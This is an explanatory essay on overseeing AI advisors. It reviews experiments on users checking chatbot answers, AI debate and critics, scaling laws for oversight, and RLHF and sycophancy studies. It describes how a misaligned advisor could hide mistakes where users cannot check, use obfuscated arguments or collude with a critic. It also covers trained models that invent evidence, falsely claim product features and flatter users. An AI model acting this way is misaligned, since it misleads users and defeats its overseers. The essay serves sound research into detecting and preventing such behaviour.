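### Answering what one knows and accepting the rest

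An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had a much more encouraging result. People working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, both on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
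| Model with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants reported cross-examining the model by asking it about each option separately and restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. If these methods produced the gains, they would be promising tools for overseeing AI.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because difficult questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever method people use.

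But participants could also have reached roughly this score by accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, they must know about 43 percent of the answers to score 57.2 percent alone. If they then accept the model's answers on the other 57 percent, and 57.2 percent of those are right, they will score 75.6 percent. They actually scored 75.4 percent. The model probably did worse on the questions people didn't know, though, and if so, participants must have contributed something more.

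For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 percent, about five points below the actual result, so participants seem to have done some real checking. They asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, which required no special knowledge to see whether a quotation was genuine.

Users can score well without catching any misleading advice if they answer the questions they know and accept the advisor's answers to the rest. In an invented example, a user faces 100 two-option questions, knows the answers to 40 and would guess the other 60, for an expected score of 70. The advisor gets 75 right. An honest advisor's 25 mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, while a misaligned advisor puts them all among the 60 the user doesn't know. With the misaligned advisor, the user would still score 75, five more than expected without advice, despite accepting all 25 wrong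 answers.

| | Honest advisor | Misaligned advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 40 questions the user knows | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong on the other 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 15 | 25 |
| User's score | 85 | 75 |

With the honest advisor, the user scores higher than either of them would alone, without examining any arguments. With the misaligned advisor, the user accepts all 25 misleading answers but still scores higher than they would alone. They never see the misaligned advisor make a mistake, so they would probably trust it more than the honest one.

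The rule also becomes less useful as honest models improve. Once a model's knowledge includes everything the user knows, the user has nothing to correct and gets the same score as the model. An overseer who follows this rule then adds nothing to the model's answers, even if the two once performed well together.

### Who checks, and what they find

Recchia and colleagues paid people to research every question, whereas Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let users decide whether to check. They showed 199 people six questions with a chatbot's answer to each, put a web search one click away and tracked the pages that participants opened. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

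Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked, but those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. The researchers measured trust at the end, so what people found may have affected it. Still, the people a misaligned advisor could most easily mislead seem to be the least likely to check what it tells them.

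Opening more web pages was not associated with more correct answers. One reason may be that the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a whole group of insects. Someone who searched could easily find the same mistake. This makes the study a harsh test of whether people can check an honest chatbot, but a fair test of whether they can check a misaligned advisor, which could deliberately choose falsehoods that are repeated on the web.

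People who consulted other AI tools answered more questions correctly, mainly by confirming answers that were already right. Their accuracy did not reliably improve when the chatbot was wrong.

Searching can even strengthen a false belief. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, searching made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

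### A button that checks the answer

If people search too little or search badly, a tool could do part of the searching for them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people each ask a health chatbot one question, and the chatbot gave all of them false information. One claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

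Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were given a button that checked whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer, and either had to click it or could choose to. The rest had neither. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of those who could choose used the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked it, not among those who just saw the icon. Labels in the bookshop and a disclosure about the bank had similarly little effect.

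Nearly half is a high rate for an optional check, but these people were testing a new product and had only one answer to consider. Somebody who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would probably click less often. Those who chose to click may also have been more suspicious already, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the tool. The compulsory button avoids that problem.

Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so any increase in suspicion looked like an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them trust the chatbot less. The button was also part of the same website as the chatbot, and a company that wanted to mislead its customers could build a button that approved the company's own claims.

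### When the advisor is much stronger than the checker

These experiments tested honest mistakes or false statements the researchers chose, not a capable model trying to get past a person's checks. Recchia and colleagues also used models much weaker than newer ones, and nearly all their participants were laypeople. They note that experts might do better and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods of oversight.

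As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but a layperson's research becomes less useful for finding those that remain. Suppose a user's own research gives the right answer 73 percent of the time, as it did for the ten people without AI, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's.

| Advisor's accuracy | Advisor is right when the research agrees | Advisor is right when the research disagrees |
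|---|---|---|
| 75% | 89% | 53% |
| 95% | 98% | 88% |

When the user's research contradicts the weaker advisor's answer, the disagreement is a valuable warning. The user can't tell who is right, but knows that the question needs more work or an expert. If the stronger advisor gave the answer, the user should usually conclude that their own research went wrong. This benefits a misaligned advisor that is right about nearly everything else, because when it does mislead the user, the user may find good evidence against the advice and reasonably dismiss that evidence.

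The calculation also assumes that the user does the research before seeing the advisor's answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people saw GPT-4's answer first, and their research mostly made them surer of it. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for its answer, and one said this helped them avoid being "primed into believing false answers". Even when the user reaches a conclusion first, the gap in skill between user and advisor determines whether a disagreement is worth acting on. A specialist who is right 95 percent of the time when working alone would, after disagreeing with the stronger advisor, treat the two answers as equally likely to be right and check again.

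## Hearing a second advisor argue the other side

A user whose research is too weak to challenge a strong advisor can have another strong advisor do it. In a debate, the opposing advisor points out the flaw in a bad argument, so the judge only has to recognize it.

Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may raise the rent this year. One advisor says yes and quotes clause 14 of a 40-page lease, which allows annual increases. The quotation is accurate, so the tenant finds nothing wrong when checking it. A second advisor, whose goal is to win the argument, points to clause 31, which rules out increases in the first two years. The tenant now has to read one more clause instead of 40 pages. If the first advisor replies that clause 31 covers only service charges, the tenant can reread it to check. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the dispute keeps narrowing like this until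 the judge, here the tenant, can settle the debate by checking one small claim.

The judge can also learn from the claims an opponent leaves alone. The opponent has good reason to attack weak claims, so a claim it doesn't attack is probably sound. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why the debaters in their experiment backed up their claims with fewer quotations than lone consultants did.

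An advisor that expects its opponent to expose false claims has less reason to make them. But this works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which is the central assumption behind debate.

### An argument with too many steps

The assumption can fail when an argument is long. Suppose a misaligned advisor presents a 200-step calculation with one wrong step, and the judge has time to check ten. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, the judge needs to check only that one. If the opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake, the judge can do no better than check ten steps at random, which gives a 5 percent chance of finding it. The opponent can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound calculation.

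Researchers call this problem *obfuscated arguments*. Making both advisors more capable doesn't necessarily solve it, because a more capable advisor can also build longer and subtler arguments. Michael and colleagues hope that the judge would at least stay unsure instead of becoming confident in the wrong answer. That requires judges who know when they are unsure, but the judges in their experiment were overconfident whenever they felt more than 90 percent certain.

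The experiments with human judges provide almost no evidence about this problem, because their debates were too short for anyone to hide a mistake among 200 steps. The debates in Michael and colleagues' study averaged about 1,000 words, and later researchers set limits of a few hundred words.

### Stories the judge could not read

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered two-option questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the version called consultancy, the judge heard from only one advisor, who had twice as much space per turn.

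In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with language models as advisors. To make the arguments more persuasive, they had the advisor model write 16 versions of each and used the one that another model predicted the judge would like best.

| Advisors and judges | Judge alone | One advisor, wrong half the time | Debate |
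|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisors, human judges (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as advisor, human judges (2023) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as advisor, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as advisor, AI judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the judges' mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. In 46 percent of the mistakes in debate, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

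Debate made no difference with GPT-4 in 2023, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it defended a wrong answer and only 74 percent if it defended a right one. Khan and colleagues found that, with AI judges, more persuasive consultants (advisors arguing alone) made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave no such consistent advantage in one-sided conversations about conspiracy theories.

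These judges, though, were at a disadvantage only because they lacked a document. They could understand a decisive quotation as soon as they saw it, and the software guaranteed that the quotation was real. Khan and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

Kenton and colleagues therefore added mathematics, logic, science and other subjects in which the judge saw the same material as the advisors but was less capable. They used AI judges throughout. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on questions about a text hidden from the judge but made little or no difference on the others. Even on the questions about a text, judges did best when they could read it themselves. So debate seems better at giving the judge missing facts than at making up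 for the judge's lower ability.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses claims about COVID-19 because people have strong feelings about the subject, whereas they are unlikely to have strong feelings about a science fiction story they haven't read. The participants were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, and rated each claim before and after three rounds with either one or two GPT-4o advisors. A lone advisor defended a randomly assigned answer, and all advisors could cite scientific sources.

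| Share of correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream judges, one advisor | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62% | 69% |
| Sceptical judges, one advisor | 59% | 64% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by seven percentage points. A single advisor made mainstream judges worse, mainly by talking them out of right answers. Mainstream judges who had been right gave in 60 percent of the time when it argued against them, compared with 39 percent for sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be more careful with an AI's advice, but the groups were small and may have differed in other ways. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over a single advisor could be due to chance.

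In the final version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added human judges for claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, debate outperformed a single advisor by 4 to 10 percent.

The most recent large test with people is less clear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 participants on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants were selected so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The advisors were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 limited to 100 words per turn, and each participant judged only one exchange.

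| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor, wrong half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by discussion with other participants | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, followed by discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

*The "after" figures are from before any discussion.*

The researchers base their main conclusion on the second row, which shows the only statistically reliable change. But that group happened to start well below 50 percent, so its accuracy would have risen by about nine points if everyone had tossed a coin the second time. The three debate groups together are better evidence because their average starting accuracy was close to 50 percent. It rose by about ten points, to 59 percent. That is probably a real improvement, but these judges still chose the wrong answer about two times in five.

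Discussing the debate with other participants did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the participants' separate judgments into majority decisions. After the debate, these were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65.3 percent when more confident participants' votes counted more. If three people are each right 60 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right about 65 percent of the time. Discussion can undo this gain by leading them to make the same mistakes.

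### An advisor that chooses its own answer

All these experiments with human judges compared debate with a lone advisor that was wrong about half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the advisor chooses its own answer, so a good advisor is usually right.

The figures of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges with one advisor ended up right in 84 percent of the sessions in which the advisor was right and in 37 percent of those in which it was wrong. If the advisor is right with probability p, they would therefore be right with probability

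0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

When p is about 70 percent, this equals the 70 percent that judges achieved with debate. If the advisor is right more often than that, judges would do better without the opponent. For the human advisors in the study by Michael and colleagues, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86 percent.

But accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. The next table applies these figures to 100 questions, 90 of which the advisor gets right. It assumes judges in a debate are equally accurate whichever side is right.

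| | One advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 76 | 63 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 14 | 27 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 4 | 7 |

With an opponent, the judge accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects about 12 more right ones. Hearing the opponent is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is more likely for a question about pensions than for one about train times. A judge who accepted everything would be right 90 times, more often than in either column, but would accept all ten wrong answers.

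Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off with AI judges. They compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other has to oppose it. Judges in open debate rejected wrong answers much more often, but accepted right answers somewhat less often. The best judge's overall accuracy was about the same in both setups on questions without a hidden text, but accuracy was lower in open debate on questions with one.

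The estimate above may overstate how well judges do with a single advisor. When an advisor chooses a wrong answer itself, the question is usually hard, and Kenton and colleagues' judges caught fewer of these errors than of wrong answers the advisor was assigned to defend. The estimate also can't replace an experiment, and there appears to be no published comparison of full debate with open consultancy using human judges. The closest is a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people who read one argument for each answer did slightly better than those who questioned the model, but no better than the model alone.

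### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the fairer comparison, but with AI judges. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In open consultancy, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the paper's version of debate, the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the strong model that could either agree or disagree. Neither copy had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

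They tested programming problems and logic puzzles, and added mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They scored the judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 for wrong solutions combines the share of them that the judge catches with the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are justified. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for right solutions, and a perfect judge scores 1.

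| Task, advisor and judge | Solution only | One advisor | Advisor and critic | Gain in plain accuracy from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 10.8 points |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 10.9 points |
| Code: Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 7.6 points |
| Code: gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.3 points* |
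| Code: Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.6 points* |
| Maths: Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.5 points |
| Maths: gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 5.0 points |
| Maths: Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.5 points* |

*\* Could be due to chance. The gains compare the "advisor and critic" format with the "one advisor" format.*

Where the critic helped on code and logic, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This is a better result than human judges got in the COVID-19 debates, probably because this critic could agree with a right answer instead of having to attack it. On code, a second advisor that independently solved the problem and defended its own answer did not help as much as a critic, so the benefit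 didn't come just from using more computing power.

In mathematics, all three judges did worse after the advisor defended its solution than when they saw only the solution (the "solution only" column), because the defence persuaded them to approve wrong answers. For two of the three, the critic only undid part or all of that damage, which could have been avoided more simply by not letting the advisor argue.

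Almost all of the critic's benefit came from its opening statement, which corresponds to pointing out clause 31 in the lease example. Letting the two sides answer each other is supposed to narrow the dispute, but it made no measurable difference on code and logic.

### The dispute over the measure

A commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. The measure rewards a balanced mix of verdicts, and a judge who hears only one side will tend to agree with that side. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90 percent at random gets about 0.40, although both are right half the time.

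In their reply, Elasky and colleagues defended the choice but accepted that this was a gap in their paper. Plain accuracy has the opposite bias, because most of the solutions were right. A judge who approved every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be 60.8 percent accurate. They then calculated the scores of random judges that approved solutions as often as the real judges did. On code with the larger Qwen models, the random judges scored only 0.01 higher in debate than in consultancy, while the real judges scored 0.14 higher. They also published the plain accuracies shown in the table above.

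The reply confirms that debate has an advantage where one was reported, but the gain in correct verdicts is smaller than macro-F1 suggests. In mathematics with the larger Qwen models, a 0.15 difference in macro-F1 corresponds to 2.5 more correct verdicts per hundred.

The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that this looked less like debate than like a grader with extra help, since neither model was trying to win with a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial, and said that they also want to train models in the version where one side has to lose. For now, their results are evidence about catching a strong model's honest mistakes, but a misaligned advisor would choose mistakes that its critic was likely to miss.

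### Judges who copy the critic

The critic did not help the weakest judges. Elasky and colleagues report that a judge must be capable enough to benefit from a critic, and that this threshold differs between tasks. Judges below it summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The researchers also reviewed correct verdicts by the gpt-oss judge on code. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 82 percent of them when it heard one advisor, but in only 31 percent when it also heard a critic.

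A second possible reason is that in the pairings where debate failed on code, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. The researchers think debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks what the critic says. With so few pairings, they can't separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of the models' general ability.

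Even the stronger judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. On code and logic, the judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic's own score. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on the hardest problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, even though they told it to check both sides itself.

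A judge that copies a better critic gets better results as long as the critic is honest, but it has replaced one advisor it can't check with another. If the critic is the misaligned one, it can talk the judge out of good advice just as easily.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, which is no better than guessing.

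### What happens as the skill gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the effect of the skill gap. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something, and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

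1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and the overseer's chances shrink as its rating falls behind the opponent's.

The ratings in a game are not the same as general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expect a model's game rating to follow its general rating, g, in three stages:

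- constant at E₁ while g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play (a toddler loses every game of chess)
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂, where each general point adds α points in the game
- constant again above g₂, because there is nothing left to learn (two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw).

The slope α determines how much a general skill gap affects who wins. In an invented game where equally capable models are evenly matched and both sides have a slope of one half, an opponent that is 400 points stronger in general is 200 points stronger in the game, and the overseer wins 24 percent of the time. If both slopes are one, the gap in the game is the full 400 points and the overseer wins 9 percent of the time. If the opponent's slope is zero, making the opponent more capable doesn't lower the overseer's chance of winning.

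Debate came close to that last case. Two copies of a model argued over questions that invite common misconceptions, and the overseer judged. The debaters' rating hardly changed with their general ability, presumably because a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent. More capable judges did better. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, both debaters' and judges' performance stayed mostly flat as their general ability rose.

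The party game Mafia more closely resembles detecting a misaligned advisor. One of six players is secretly the Mafia and eliminates another player every night. The players discuss who it might be each day and vote someone out. Greater ability helped both sides, but it helped the five innocent players more than the Mafia.

Engels and colleagues then used these lines to estimate how well a weak but trusted model could oversee a much stronger one through a chain of checks, in which the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time succeeds 51 percent of the time. At a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of checks, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time for debate and 13.5 percent for Mafia. Both figures fall as the gap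 widens.

These two numbers have different baselines. A judge who guesses picks the right side in half of all debates, so 51.7 percent is less than two points better than having no oversight. As the gap widens, the curve for debate levels off at about 50 percent because the judge is reduced to guessing, and debate no longer offers any protection. In Mafia, players who act at random almost never win, so 13.5 percent reflects some skill, but the overseers still fail more than six times in seven.

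The estimates depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the models tested. Engels and colleagues also used prompts to make models deceptive, and both the judges and the villagers were AI models. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about how a person would do with a much stronger advisor. The reason for the decline applies more generally. A stronger opponent can offset a stronger liar's advantage, but it can't give the judge the ability to tell which of them is right.

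### Finding a real opponent

The experimenters also gave every judge a guarantee that ordinary users don't have. In the debates with assigned sides, exactly one answer was right and one advisor defended it, so a judge who picked the right answer had also identified the misleading advisor. The player in the first Deception Chess game was similarly guaranteed that one of the three advisors was honest. Without such a guarantee, a customer who asks two chatbots about pensions may hear arguments for two bad funds, choose the better one, and wrongly conclude that the chatbot recommending it was helping them.

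The second advisor must also have a reason to expose the first. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing. Even if they don't cooperate, two copies of a model, or two similarly trained models, may overlook the same mistakes. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the advisor and critic were copies of one model and the judge came from the same company. After a reader suggested it, the researchers planned to repeat the experiments with models from different companies. They expected shared blind spots to matter more than any advantage related models might have in understanding each other.

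## What happens when people's approval is used to train the advisor

In the experiments so far, people's judgments had no effect on the advisor, but when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, those ratings shape its later advice.

The usual method is the one described at the start, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The model that predicts raters' choices is the *reward model*, and it does this by giving each answer a score. Under the usual formula, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

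e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

so equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. During training, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

The reward model learns which answers raters chose, but not whether they were right to choose them. A rater who cannot tell good advice from convincing bad advice therefore rewards both. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about pensions and gets 60 right. If it answers plainly, raters approve 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. If it answers in a polished style, with confident wording and plenty of statistics, they approve 90 percent of the right answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones.

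| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers that raters approve | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 16 | 28 |
| Total approved | 64 | 82 |
| Raters' mistakes | 28 | 34 |

Training on approval pushes the chatbot towards the polished style. Its approval rises by 18 points, but it gives no more right answers than before, and two thirds of the increase comes from people approving wrong answers. A developer who saw only the ratings would think the chatbot had improved.

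This chatbot is misaligned because its training pushes it towards answers people approve of, even when a correct answer would get less approval. Nobody told it to mislead anyone, and it can do so without planning to deceive or internally representing its wrong answers as wrong. People already have trouble telling an advisor's mistakes from an intent to mislead, and this chatbot may have no such intent.

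### A test with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this with people. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks, then had people judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had the passage but only three minutes to decide, which is too little time to read it all. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

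For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Passages, specialized reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
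|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the specialized reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the wrong programs now often passed all of those tests, and their code was harder to read. On the passages, the trained model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement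 learning itself, therefore seem to have caused the problem.

### A model that could not see the answer

That conclusion needs a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When the researchers reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

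A model in this position can learn to sound right but not to be right more often. Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and had the newer model reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they used the newer model without the previously missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance.

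They reran only this setting and did not repeat the part with human raters. The programming task had a milder version of the issue, since the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The training also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check long sources either.

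The raters approved more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. But it's poor evidence that ordinary training usually does this, because a model that can find the right answer may win more approval by giving it. The danger is greatest on questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer reliably. People may well want a strong advisor's help most on those questions.

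### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. Another language model simulated the customers and raters, so the experiment only approximates real shopping. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

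When ratings were collected right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real score fell. In the shopping task, that score ended below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it, when none did.

Liang and colleagues then let the rater see a simulated outcome first, such as whether the television turned out to have the feature. Satisfaction and real scores now rose together. The method works because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome the rater sees. In an online study, people who used chatbots trained this way also made better decisions and were more satisfied.

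This gives raters the ground-truth feedback that users often lack in ordinary life. Such feedback is easy to provide for a television, because the catalogue lists its resolution. For a pension, the simulation would have to forecast decades of markets and the saver's working life, and the training would be only as good as those forecasts.

### Why people reward flattery

Besides making mistakes about facts, raters may prefer an advisor that agrees with them. AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, led a study of it that *Science* published in 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the study compared 11 language models with people on questions about personal conflicts, and the models endorsed the user's position 49 percent more often than people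 did. When users described harmful or illegal behaviour, the models endorsed it 47 percent of the time.

More than 2,400 participants then talked with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI about a conflict. Some were given a dilemma based on an online forum post whose writer had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers, and others used a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked with the flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and said they were less likely to apologize or make amends. They also trusted its responses more and were more inclined to return with similar questions.

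Participants rated both AIs as equally objective, and Stanford concludes that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. This is indirect evidence, since someone who thinks they are right will naturally think an AI that agrees is being objective. But the flattery was also hard to see, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend. The model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

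It's harder to say how much worse off these users were. The forum dilemmas had a consensus to compare with, but nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. People's preference for the flattering advisor is what matters for training, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that the advisor harmed each of them.

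Anthropic reached a similar view in research from 2024, quoted by Fortune (2026): sycophancy is common among AI assistants, and human preferences for it are probably part of the cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference can have a large effect. In their idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

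e^(β × score)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer agreement to correction 55 percent of the time. Under the rater formula, agreement then scores 0.2 points higher than correction. The table shows how often two hypothetical chatbots would agree with the user after training. It assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score and that all corrections get the same lower score.

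| Training pressure (β) | Agreed 30% of the time before | Agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 3% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

The raters are nearly indifferent, but the first chatbot ends up almost always agreeing with the falsehood. The second is better protected because it seldom agreed to begin with, and a chatbot that never agreed would not start. This kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so the user is most at risk where the model is unsure.

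Shapira and colleagues found in their computational experiments that such differences in score were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. To use this, a developer would first have to identify the prompts that contain a false belief, which is difficult for questions that raters can't judge.

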